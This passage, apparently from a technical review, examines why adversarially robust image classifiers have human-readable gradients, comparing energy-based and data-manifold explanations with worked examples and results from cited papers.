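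ℓ2 training has its own effect on the direction of the gradient, at least in a simple model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyzes two classes that are Gaussian clouds with different means. Suppose the means differ by 1 in one feature and by 0.1 in another, and the features have variances of 1 and 0.01. The most accurate linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights in the ratio 1 to 10. Its gradient points mostly along the second feature, even though the classes differ mainly in the first. As ε grows, ℓ2 training evens out the variances that the classifier uses, and the gradient turns toward the line between the two means. For images, that would make it look more like the difference between an average cat and an average dog.

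None of this shows which norm gives more readable gradients, because a sparse map can be easier to read but can also leave out most of the object. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) compared both norms on CIFAR-10 by removing the pixels with the largest or smallest gradients and retraining networks on what remained, much as Shah and colleagues later did. Under both norms, a larger ε generally gave gradients that ranked the pixels better, and accuracy on unaltered images fell almost in step. The exception was the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks in the test that kept the top-ranked pixels.

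This steady improvement does not necessarily contradict the peak that Srinivas and colleagues found. The two groups measured different things, and a gradient can rank pixels well without resembling the score. Srinivas and colleagues also kept strengthening the training until accuracy fell steeply. Very large budgets are probably a bad choice under either measure, because the network is no longer good at classifying the images its gradients are meant to explain.

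### Convolutional networks and transformers

Both convolutional networks and transformers can have readable gradients, and the measured differences between them are mostly in gradient size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For Swin-B, a transformer, the norms were 3,892 and 37. However, the robust Swin-B also had much higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the robust ResNet (56% against 35%) and was trained with a different recipe, so its smaller gradient may have little to do with its architecture.

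The activation function had a clearer effect. With ReLU, a ResNet-50 trained with the gradient penalty reached only 6.82% robust accuracy and 16.94% accuracy on unaltered images. Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape, raised these figures to 30.00% and 60.34%. With adversarial training, the same replacement changed robust accuracy by about one percentage point. A ReLU network's gradient changes abruptly as the image crosses from one linear region to the next, which makes a penalty on that gradient hard to minimize. Swin transformers already use smooth activations, so some apparent advantages of transformers may come from that smoothness.

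In the table, only the three Swin-B rows are directly comparable, because the other experiments used different tests of robustness and gradient quality.

| Method | Threat model | Robustness reached | Gradient quality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, Swin-B, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0% | Correlation with edges −0.45 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, Swin-B, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 56.12% | Correlation with edges +0.56 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
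| Gradient-norm penalty, Swin-B, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 51.58% | Correlation with edges +0.56 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| Adversarial training with small ε, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, from 1/255 | Little to none with the weakest training | Readable in example pictures; small ε also improved localization on CUB | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| Randomized smoothing, ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ2 | Guaranteed radius that depends on σ and the image | Gradient ascent draws features of the target class | Kaur and colleagues |
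| Training with noise, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None (random noise) | Output less sensitive to random perturbations | Similarity to the score peaks at intermediate robustness | Srinivas and colleagues |
| 1-Lipschitz network with optimal-transport loss, ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ2 | Guaranteed radius of at least \|f(x)\| with two classes | μFidelity 0.240, against 0.004 for a standard network | Serrurier and colleagues |

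## Classifiers read as models of the image distribution

All the methods in the table make a classifier less sensitive to small changes in the image, but that alone doesn't explain why the remaining sensitivity should follow the outline of a bird. One proposed explanation is that every classifier contains a hidden model of which images are likely to occur, and that robust training improves this model. The gradients would then look like images because they point toward more likely images.

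### Density, score and energy

A *probability density* p(x) gives every point in pixel space a number that is high where images are common and low where they are rare. The *score* is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ₓ log p(x), and points in the direction in which p(x) increases fastest. For a one-dimensional bell curve with mean 5 and variance 4, the score is (5 − x)/4. At x = 9 it is −1, so it points back toward the mean.

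A density has to add up to 1 over the whole space, which is hard to arrange for a neural network. An *energy-based model* gets around this by letting the network output any number E(x), called the *energy*, and defining

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Low energy means high probability. Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images, which nobody can compute for photographs. But Z is the same for every image, so it drops out of the gradient, and the score is −∇ₓE(x).

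### Logits as a joint density

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, applied this idea to ordinary classifiers. Writing f_y(x) for the logit of class y, they defined a joint density of images and labels:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Summing over the classes gives a density for images alone, with energy

E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives back the softmax probabilities, so the classifier's answers stay the same. The density of images within one class is p(x | y) = p(x, y) / p(y). Since neither Z nor p(y) depends on the image,

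∇ₓ log p(x | y) = ∇ₓ f_y(x)

The gradient of the "cat" logit is therefore the score of the classifier's implied density of cat pictures. If that density resembled the real one, following the gradient would make a picture more like a real cat. But the equation holds for any softmax classifier, including one whose gradients look like static, so it isn't evidence that the implied density resembles the real one.

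Grathwohl and colleagues also trained classifiers to have a better density. Their *joint energy-based model*, or JEM, maximizes log p(y | x) + log p(x), where the first term is the usual classification objective. For the second, training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. It generates them by starting from noise and repeatedly stepping toward lower energy, with a little fresh noise at each step. JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and could produce images, but training regularly diverged and had to restart. (The balance between the two terms is also the subject of *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which concerns alignment with human perception.)

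### Shifting every logit

Suppose a classifier with two classes has logits of 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 3 to both logits doesn't change the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the added number can vary from image to image. Adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient from ∇f_y to ∇f_y + ∇g. Someone could therefore choose g so that every logit gradient looks like a teapot, without changing any of the classifier's predictions.

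The shift does change the implied density. Adding 3 to the logits of one image multiplies its density by e³, or about 20, relative to other images. JEM training uses this degree of freedom, which ordinary training leaves unused, to model p(x).

The argument applies only to gradients of individual logits. A log-probability is f_y − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), and g cancels because it appears in both terms. Gradients of probabilities, of the difference between two logits and of the cross-entropy loss, which Tsipras and colleagues plotted, are also unaffected. The argument does apply to the gradient of the target-class logit, which Kaur and colleagues followed, and to most published gradient maps of a winning class.

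Srinivas and Fleuret also gave a weaker argument against loss gradients. Adding a wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001, but can change its slope by 10. This alters the classifier slightly, whereas the logit shift leaves it unchanged. Robustness doesn't strictly rule out the wave either, because it only requires that the loss not rise far within ε.

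### Changing the implied density directly

If logit gradients could be anything, why do they have any structure in real networks? Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis was that the implied density partly matches the real one, and that improving the match would improve the gradients. They tested it with *score matching*, which minimizes the following average over real images:

J = E[ ½‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖² + tr(∇ₓ² log p(x)) ]

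The second term adds up the curvature of log p in every pixel direction. This sum is negative at a peak, so a low J means that real images lie near peaks of the density. Up to a constant, J equals half the average squared distance between the model's score and the true score, even though the true score doesn't appear in J.

They trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The first was trained normally, the second added score matching, and the third added a penalty on the size of the gradient. The fourth used "anti-score-matching", which raised the curvature, up to a ceiling, to make the network a worse model of the image density. They then generated images by gradient ascent on a logit and measured how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.

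| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-size penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

None of the generated images looked realistic. The gradient maps followed a similar pattern. Anti-score-matching produced the noisiest maps, while score matching and the gradient penalty produced much clearer ones. The clearer maps were also better at identifying pixels the classifier did not need. Even when the classifier was the ordinary network, they did this better than the network's own gradients.

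The experiment is useful because it changed the density in both directions and the gradients changed with it. But the gradient penalty, which is not explicitly connected to modeling images, did better than score matching at generating them. The first term of J is itself a gradient penalty, so smaller gradients may account for most of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded instead that the penalty implicitly models the density, but left open why. They only conjectured that adversarial training has the same effect, since none of their four networks used it.

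### How adversarial training changes the energy

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, did examine adversarially trained networks. With E(x, y) = −f_y(x), the cross-entropy loss is

L = E(x, y) − E(x)

In their account, an attack finds a point close to a real image where E(x, y) is high, and the training update then lowers the energy at that point. Repeating this many times leaves a low, flat region of energy around each real image, where a standard classifier's energy is steep. Consistent with this, measurements over 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 showed that attacks raised E(x, y) and updates lowered it again.

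The updates moved E(x) up in some epochs and down in others, as expected from the loss. With two classes, the loss pushes the correct logit up and the other down by equal amounts, so E(x) tends to rise if the correct class has less than half the probability and to fall if it has more. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) gives a related account, in which attacked images have the role that generated images have in JEM training.

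In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) found that attacks aiming for any wrong answer lowered E(x), so the model assigned the attacked images higher probability than the originals. Attacks aimed at a particular class raised E(x). The first result is compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues, because an attack can raise E(x, y) while lowering E(x). For example, if the first class is correct and an attack changes the logits from (2, 0) to (1.5, 4), E(x, y) rises from −2 to −1.5 while E(x) falls from −2.13 to −4.08.

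Mirza and colleagues also found that the energies of original and attacked images diverge sharply late in training, when robust overfitting sets in. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls while the training loss keeps improving. In a follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) reduced this overfitting with a penalty based on energy, which suggests that the divergence contributes to the overfitting.

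Zhu and colleagues measured the score-matching quantity J for p(x | y). It was 6.97 for a standard classifier, 2.83 for an adversarially trained one, 0.330 for JEM, and 0.023 for their own method, JEAT, which combines adversarial and JEM training. They took the falling values as evidence that the model's score was approaching the real one. However, a completely flat density has no gradient or curvature, so its J is exactly zero, and a perfect model's J is below zero. By this measure, all four classifiers are worse models of photographs than a flat density, which assigns static the same probability density as a photograph. The figures support the claim that adversarial training flattens the energy, but they don't show that it makes the network a better model of images.

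### Why cross-entropy doesn't fix the density

The logit shift is a serious problem for the density explanation. It leaves the loss unchanged on both original and attacked images, so the adversarial training objective does not constrain g. Two networks could make identical predictions under every possible attack and still imply very different densities.

In real networks, though, g isn't random. In most classifiers, the logit for class j is w_j · h(x) plus a constant, where h(x) is the vector of last-layer activations. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to w_j is (p_j − 1)h for the correct class and p_j h for every other class, and these gradients add up to zero across classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum toward zero, so the logits add up to roughly the same constant for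 every image.

Take two equally common classes with logits a and −a. Then 2a is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and if those probabilities are exactly right, Bayes' rule gives

∇f_cat = ½ (∇ log p(x | cat) − ∇ log p(x | dog))

This is half the difference between the true scores, so anything that makes a picture more plausible as a photograph of either animal, such as realistic lighting, cancels out. The energy, −log(eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ), depends only on how confident the network is, so a confidently classified patch of static counts as more probable than an ambiguous photograph. This explains why logit gradients aren't arbitrary in practice, but it gives no reason to expect them to match the score of real cat pictures, with or without adversarial training.

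### Training for robustness and generation together

We can also test the density explanation by checking whether robustness and a good model of images go together. JEM has an explicit density objective, but Zhu and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at only 6.11% under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. Against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, its robust accuracy is 40.5%, compared with about 76% for adversarial training.

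Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, compared E(x, y) for original and attacked CIFAR-10 images. The average gap was 10.18 for a standard classifier, 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 for an adversarially trained network. This gap is how far the correct class's logit moves under attack, so their conclusion that closing it makes a network robust is close to true by definition. Their more informative finding is that JEMs bring the energies of real and *generated* images together much more than adversarial training does.

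Their method, EB-JDAT, tries to align all three. It searches for high-energy images near each real one, trains the network to lower their energy, and keeps JEM's term for generated images. The best version had 90.39% accuracy and 66.30% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. (The introduction gives 68.76% as the AutoAttack figure, but that is the result for a 20-step PGD attack.)

*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced JEM's unstable sampling. Its method, DAT, starts from photographs of unrelated things and uses PGD to move them toward a class. It then trains the network to use energy to distinguish the resulting images from real ones, alongside ordinary adversarial training. None of its training runs diverged, and the method scaled to ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

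The table uses the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares generated and real images through another network's representations. Lower is better.

| Classifier | Attack | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, JEM | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 | Jiang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, EB-JDAT without its energy terms | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 | Jiang and colleagues |
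| CIFAR-10, the same with its energy terms | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 | Jiang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ℓ2, 0.5 | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 | Yin and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, DAT | ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 | Yin and colleagues |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, adversarial training | ℓ2, 3.0 | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 | Yin and colleagues |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, DAT | ℓ2, 3.0 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 | Yin and colleagues |

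In each comparison, training the energy greatly improved generation but raised robustness by less than two points or not at all. A network can evidently be robust even when its density is a poor model of the images. The FID of 173.53 probably exaggerates how poor the density is, since that training run collapsed at epoch 41. FID also depends on where generation starts. Jiang and colleagues list one robust network with an FID of 30.74 from the starting points its designers used and 177.92 from the ones Jiang and colleagues used.

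Another example is a large ImageNet network, a ConvNeXt adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Yin and colleagues searched for the number of gradient steps that gave the best FID and found that it was zero, so following the network's gradients only made the starting photographs worse. After DAT training, the network's FID was 3.29, about as good as a specialized image generator's.

Even DAT doesn't learn a full probability density. Yin and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, its energy E(x) is zero for every image that can occur, whether common or rare, and zero or higher for everything else. *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, by Yin, Li and Rohde, had earlier shown a similar result for a model without classes. A network may therefore be able to draw a convincing dog without modeling how probable each image is. It may be enough for its gradients to point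 toward the set of real images, which a classifier could achieve by being insensitive to changes that lead away from that set.

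## Why robust gradients look like images: insensitivity off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues built an explanation on this idea. They assume that natural images lie on or near a *data manifold*, a smooth surface in pixel space with far fewer dimensions than the space itself. Brightening a photograph of a dog, or moving the dog's ear slightly, gives another plausible photograph, so these changes run along the surface. Adding static moves the image off it. They argue that robust training mostly removes a classifier's sensitivity to changes that lead off the manifold, leaving a gradient made up of changes that occur between real images, which people can recognize.

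### Sensitivity on and off the manifold

At an image x on the manifold, the *tangent space* is the flat space of directions in which a tiny step stays on the manifold, to a first approximation. Any vector in pixel space splits into a part in the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it. Noise u has an on-manifold part u_on and an off-manifold part u_off, and a gradient g has parts g_on and g_off.

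An output f has *relative off-manifold robustness* ρ₁ if

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] ≤ ρ₁

A low ρ₁ means that the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the output's response. The gradient has *on-manifold alignment* ρ₂ if

‖g − g_on‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ₂

and a low ρ₂ means that the gradient lies almost entirely in the tangent space.

Srinivas and colleagues proved that these two ratios are equal for very small Gaussian noise. A small step u changes the output by about g · u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average of (g · u)² is σ²‖g‖². For the off-manifold part of the step, u_off, the change g · u_off equals g_off · u, so its average square is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing the second average by the first leaves ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖², which is also the alignment ratio because g − g_on is g_off.

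Suppose pixel space has two dimensions, the manifold runs along the first axis, and the gradient is (3, 1). The off-manifold part is (0, 1), so the alignment ratio is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. Random noise (u₁, u₂) changes the output by 3u₁ + u₂, which has an average square of 10σ². The off-manifold part contributes σ² of this, which is also a ratio of 0.1.

In high dimensions, a gradient unrelated to the manifold points almost entirely off it. If the CIFAR-10 manifold had 20 dimensions, a gradient in a random direction would have, on average, 20/3,072, or 0.65%, of its squared length in the tangent space.

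The theorem is close to a change of wording. It doesn't show that any classifier has either property, or that on-manifold gradients are readable. (It also applies only to small noise. On a strongly curved manifold, a larger step at right angles to the surface could land on another part of it.)

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, had already tested how readable these maps are. They generated handwritten digits with a network that turns ten numbers into an image of 1,024 pixels, so they knew the ten-dimensional manifold exactly. In 600 comparisons, participants judged the on-manifold part of a gradient-based map more structured 580 times and the off-manifold part never. This result follows partly from the setup, because even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured. A better test compared two whole maps of the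 same image. On average, the on-manifold part made up 0.38 of the length of one map and 0.32 of the other. Participants still chose the map with the larger share 315 times and the other map 143 times.

On these digits, the on-manifold part made up 0.31 of the gradient's length for a standard network and 0.68 for an ℓ2-robust one, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. The definitions above use squared length, which makes these shares roughly 10%, 46% and 1%. Robust training therefore greatly increased the on-manifold share, but slightly more than half of the gradient's squared length was still off the manifold.

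### Signal and distractor

The fact that a gradient lies on the manifold doesn't explain why it would pick out the object. Replacing the sofa behind a cat also produces a realistic photograph, but a cat classifier's output need not change. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a mask to divide each image into two parts. The *distractor* is the largest set of pixels whose contents are statistically independent of the label, and the *signal* is everything else.

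They then consider a *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which assigns exactly the right probability to each class for every image. By Bayes' rule, its gradient for class i is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

Each gradient on the right is the score of one class. Srinivas and colleagues assume that all of these scores lie in the tangent space, so their weighted sum does too. They also assume that every class has the same score, d, at a distractor pixel. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the weighted sum there is also d, and the classifier's gradient is d − d = 0. The gradient therefore lies on what they call the *signal manifold*. They hypothesize that a classifier's gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on this manifold.

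The theorem holds only if the distractor remains uninformative once the signal is known, which the definitions don't guarantee. Suppose one pixel shows the brightness of the background, and another shows the same brightness plus 1 for a cat or minus 1 for a dog. The background pixel is independent of the label, so it counts as the distractor. But the best classifier has to subtract the background pixel from the other one, so its gradient is equally large at both pixels.

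The explanation also depends on how the classes are arranged. Images off the manifold have zero probability density, so Bayes' rule can't assign them class probabilities. Srinivas and colleagues get around this by adding noise, which spreads the density over all of pixel space. But Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that the score of such a density isn't generally tangent to the manifold. When the noise is small, the score just off the manifold points almost straight back toward it.

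If cats and dogs share one flat manifold, this part of the score is the same for both classes and cancels. But suppose all cat images lie on one line and all dog images on a parallel line, spread out in the same way. Then the only direction that distinguishes the classes is perpendicular to both lines, and so is the best classifier's gradient. The theorem therefore suits tasks where the classes occupy different regions of a shared manifold.

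### Why off-manifold sensitivity should disappear first

High accuracy doesn't keep gradients on the manifold either. Bordt and colleagues constructed a task in which a classifier makes no errors, yet its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold for almost half of the images. Robust training must therefore contribute something, but it isn't obvious what, because gradient penalties, noise and ℓ2 attacks all treat every direction in pixel space alike and don't identify the manifold.

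Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments. One is that training combines the robustness term with a loss on real images, which lie on the manifold. Since g_on and g_off are at right angles, a penalty on the squared gradient separates into two parts:

loss + λ‖g‖² = (loss + λ‖g_on‖²) + λ‖g_off‖²

A network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to distinguish the classes, so reducing g_on eventually raises the loss. Reducing g_off has no such cost.

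A linear model makes this concrete. Let f = a·t + b·n, where t is the position along the manifold and n is the distance from it. Every cat image has t = 1, every dog image has t = −1, and all have n = 0. If the target outputs are also 1 and −1, training with squared error minimizes

(1 − a)² + λ(a² + b²)

The minimum is at b = 0 and a = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the model keeps a useful sensitivity of 0.91 and loses all its off-manifold sensitivity. With λ = 10, a falls to 0.09. If λ is tiny, training may end before b has changed much. With λ = 0.0001, b is still at 98% of its starting value after 10,000 gradient steps of size 0.01.

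Their other argument covers linear models more generally. With weight decay, the weight vector is a weighted sum of the training images, so if the images lie in a flat subspace, the weight vector does too. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so noise perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change the output.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for neural networks. In a deep network, the same weights determine both the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient, so training may not be able to remove one without changing the other. The splitting argument also requires the ℓ2 norm. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the approximate penalty is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which doesn't split into separate penalties on the two parts. For example, suppose the manifold runs in the direction (2, 1) and the task requires g_on = (0.8, 0.4).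 The gradient (1, 0) has the same on-manifold part, but its absolute values sum to 1, while those of (0.8, 0.4) sum to 1.2. Training against ℓ∞ attacks would therefore favor (1, 0), even though 20% of its squared length is off the manifold.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved something close to the missing step in the simple case of networks with one hidden layer, trained on data in a flat subspace. Ordinary training leaves the off-manifold part of the first-layer weights at its random initial value. If half of the hidden units are active and nearly all directions are off the manifold, this random part very probably gives g_off a length between about 0.5 and 1.

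Weight decay multiplies the leftover by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the leftover falls to 2% of its initial size after 78,000 steps, or about 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Smaller initial weights also help. In an experiment on digits reduced to 32 dimensions, they made a three-layer network harder to attack off the data subspace but hardly affected attacks within it.

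This would explain why standard gradients look like static, since their off-manifold part would be left over from random initialization. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) uses the same theory to show that the off-manifold gradients of two networks with different random starting weights are almost uncorrelated.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the leftover stops mattering if training runs to convergence. In their account, clusters of images differ slightly in off-manifold directions, like the parallel lines of cats and dogs, and standard networks learn to use these differences. Removing that sensitivity would then affect how the network handles real images.

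They also found that adding gray borders to handwritten digits made networks easier to attack under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. The borders add dimensions to pixel space but no information, so the result supports a link between vulnerability and the number of off-manifold directions. They suggest informally that adversarial training helps because the perturbed images provide training data in every direction around the manifold.

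*How to track your tangent space* (2026) explains that, by a theorem Anders and colleagues published in 2020, one can change a network's off-manifold gradients almost at will without changing its output for any image on the manifold. A loss on unaltered images therefore leaves both these gradients and the logit shift undetermined. Adversarial training also evaluates the network on images off the manifold, so it constrains the gradients, though not the logit shift.

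Proofs about adversarial training have so far used other assumptions. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) models images as a mixture of sparse features that withstand perturbation and dense features that don't. It proves that standard training mainly learns the dense features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the sparse ones. The theorem by Lunk and colleagues, in which training picks an accurate classifier with small gradients, seems closer to supporting the argument. But it assumes that images have positive density everywhere, so there are no off-manifold directions.

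### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues experimented mainly on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s they had trained for robustness in four ways, at increasing strengths. To estimate the tangent space, they used an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. The code had 128 numbers, and slightly changing each one gives a direction in pixel space. They perturbed images by a fixed distance, either within the estimated tangent space or at right angles to it, and measured how much the ResNets' output changed.

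All four kinds of training led to the same sequence, which they divide into three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold sensitivity | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
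| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

The linear model goes through similar stages as λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 and then to 10, although its labels remain correct even when a is small. According to the splitting argument, a network can't keep reducing its on-manifold sensitivity without eventually classifying worse, and sensitivity and accuracy did fall together. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that training shouldn't aim for more robustness than the Bayes-optimal classifier has, and that benchmarks should distinguish on-manifold from off-manifold robustness.

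However, a network can be more robust off the manifold than on it, in the sense of this experiment, while its gradient is still mostly off the manifold. This is because an off-manifold perturbation of fixed length is spread over 2,944 dimensions, and an on-manifold one over only 128. If a network is equally sensitive to both, 128/3,072 or about 4% of its gradient's squared length is on the manifold, the same as for a random direction. For half of the squared length to be on the manifold, the output would have to respond about 4.8 times as strongly to small on-manifold perturbations as to off-manifold ones of the same length. Alignment therefore becomes better than chance when off-manifold sensitivity drops below on-manifold sensitivity, but it is still far from complete at that point.

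The manifold's dimension is also very uncertain. Haldar and colleagues estimated its local dimension for CIFAR-10 as 9, 28 or 32, depending on the method. Melamed and colleagues needed 98 straight-line directions to capture 90% of the variance and 216 to capture 95%. Straight lines can greatly overstate the dimension of a curved surface, however. When Stanczuk and colleagues applied a linear method to a one-dimensional curve winding through 100 dimensions, it estimated the dimension as 98. An auto-encoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers also loses some fine detail, which then counts as off-manifold even though it belongs to real photographs.

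*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) instead distinguishes on- and off-manifold directions by how much the data vary along them. All of these figures describe the images, not the set of images that a network accepts as a class. That set has its own dimension, and Salvatore and colleagues studied it separately.

### Comparing gradients with the score

Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with a diffusion model's score because the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient is unknown for photographs. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which uses an older image classifier, AlexNet, and agrees well with people's judgments of whether pictures look similar. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the similarity again rose and then fell as robust training became stronger. On full-size ImageNet, they used existing robust networks and found only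 the rise.

The score is an imperfect stand-in for the Bayes-optimal gradient, because the distractor cancels out of that gradient but remains in the score. A network whose gradient correctly excluded the background could therefore match the score less well than one whose gradient included it.

The main CIFAR-10 comparison also used the sum of the gradients of all ten logits. This is an odd choice, because an ordinary classifier's logits add up to nearly the same number for every image, so the sum may be largely what remains after the individual gradients cancel. But the pattern was much the same when the comparison used only the gradient of the predicted class's logit and a diffusion model that takes the class into account.

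LPIPS is also a neural network and is sensitive to adversarial examples, so Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it on adversarially trained features in *R-LPIPS*. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) also looks for imperceptible changes that reverse its similarity judgments. Nobody attacked LPIPS in this experiment, and the example pictures show a similar peak, so the broad trend is probably real. Small differences in LPIPS are less reliable, particularly because gradient maps look quite unlike the photographs AlexNet was trained on. R-LPIPS wouldn't be a neutral replacement, since it would evaluate the gradients of robust networks using the features of another robust network.

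### Distractors in digits and photographs

Srinivas and colleagues tested the distinction between signal and distractor by placing the letter "A" above or below a handwritten digit, much as Shah and colleagues had done with a pattern of lines. Srinivas and colleagues then compared the effects of adding noise to the digit and to the letter. A standard ResNet-18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. This is good evidence for the theory when the mask is known, but the letter was the same in every image, so the letter could not have helped predict the label.

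Photographs are different, and Srinivas and colleagues accept that a dataset with many varied classes may have no distractor at all, because almost any background then provides some information about the class. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that backgrounds in ImageNet are useful for classification and that standard networks rely on them. Adversarially chosen backgrounds could make the networks misclassify 87.5% of images.

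Robust networks appear to rely on backgrounds even more than standard ones do. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) added noise to either the object or the background of photographs, much like the test with the letter "A". Robust ResNets were much less sensitive to object noise, relative to background noise, than standard ones. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) replaced each background with one from another class. This reduced the accuracy of a strongly ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for a standard one.

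These results don't contradict the theorem, because a background that predicts the class is part of the signal. But then the theory gives no reason to expect the gradient to highlight a dog and leave out the lawn it is standing on.

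## Does training for alignment with human perception produce robustness?

Most of the experiments so far made a classifier robust and then examined its gradients. Training a classifier to have readable gradients, without showing it any attacks, might also make it more robust. A stronger claim is that readable gradients guarantee robustness, in which case inspecting a network's gradient map could replace testing the network with attacks. These claims need separate evidence, because training for readable gradients could improve robustness on average even if the gradients of any particular network remain a poor guide to its robustness.

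Aligned gradients can't guarantee robustness in general. Adding a constant to a linear classifier's output moves its decision boundary without changing its gradient, so the boundary can be very close to an image even when the gradient resembles that image. The logit shift is a more extreme case, since it can put any picture into the logit gradients of a completely fragile network. But people don't normally build classifiers in these ways, so aligned gradients might still be a good sign of robustness in practice.

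### Early attempts

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suggested that interpretable networks might be hard to attack. They penalized the squared size of the loss gradient in small networks that classified digits, house numbers and letters. These networks resisted adversarial examples made on other networks, but seemed vulnerable to attacks made directly on them. Some of the successful attacks turned one digit into a recognizable picture of another, an effect the researchers examined in a pilot study with 11 people. The paper's accuracy figures came from one-step attacks, which are much weaker than AutoAttack. The penalty controlled only the size of the gradient, so the experiment couldn't show whether the gradient's appearance affected robustness.

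In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) directly trained classifiers to have loss gradients that look like real images. Their method, JARN, trains a second network to distinguish real images from the classifier's loss gradients, and trains the classifier to fool it. On CIFAR-10, JARN reached 15.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 0% for standard training. JARN also adds random noise to its training images, but training with noise alone reached only 7.48%.

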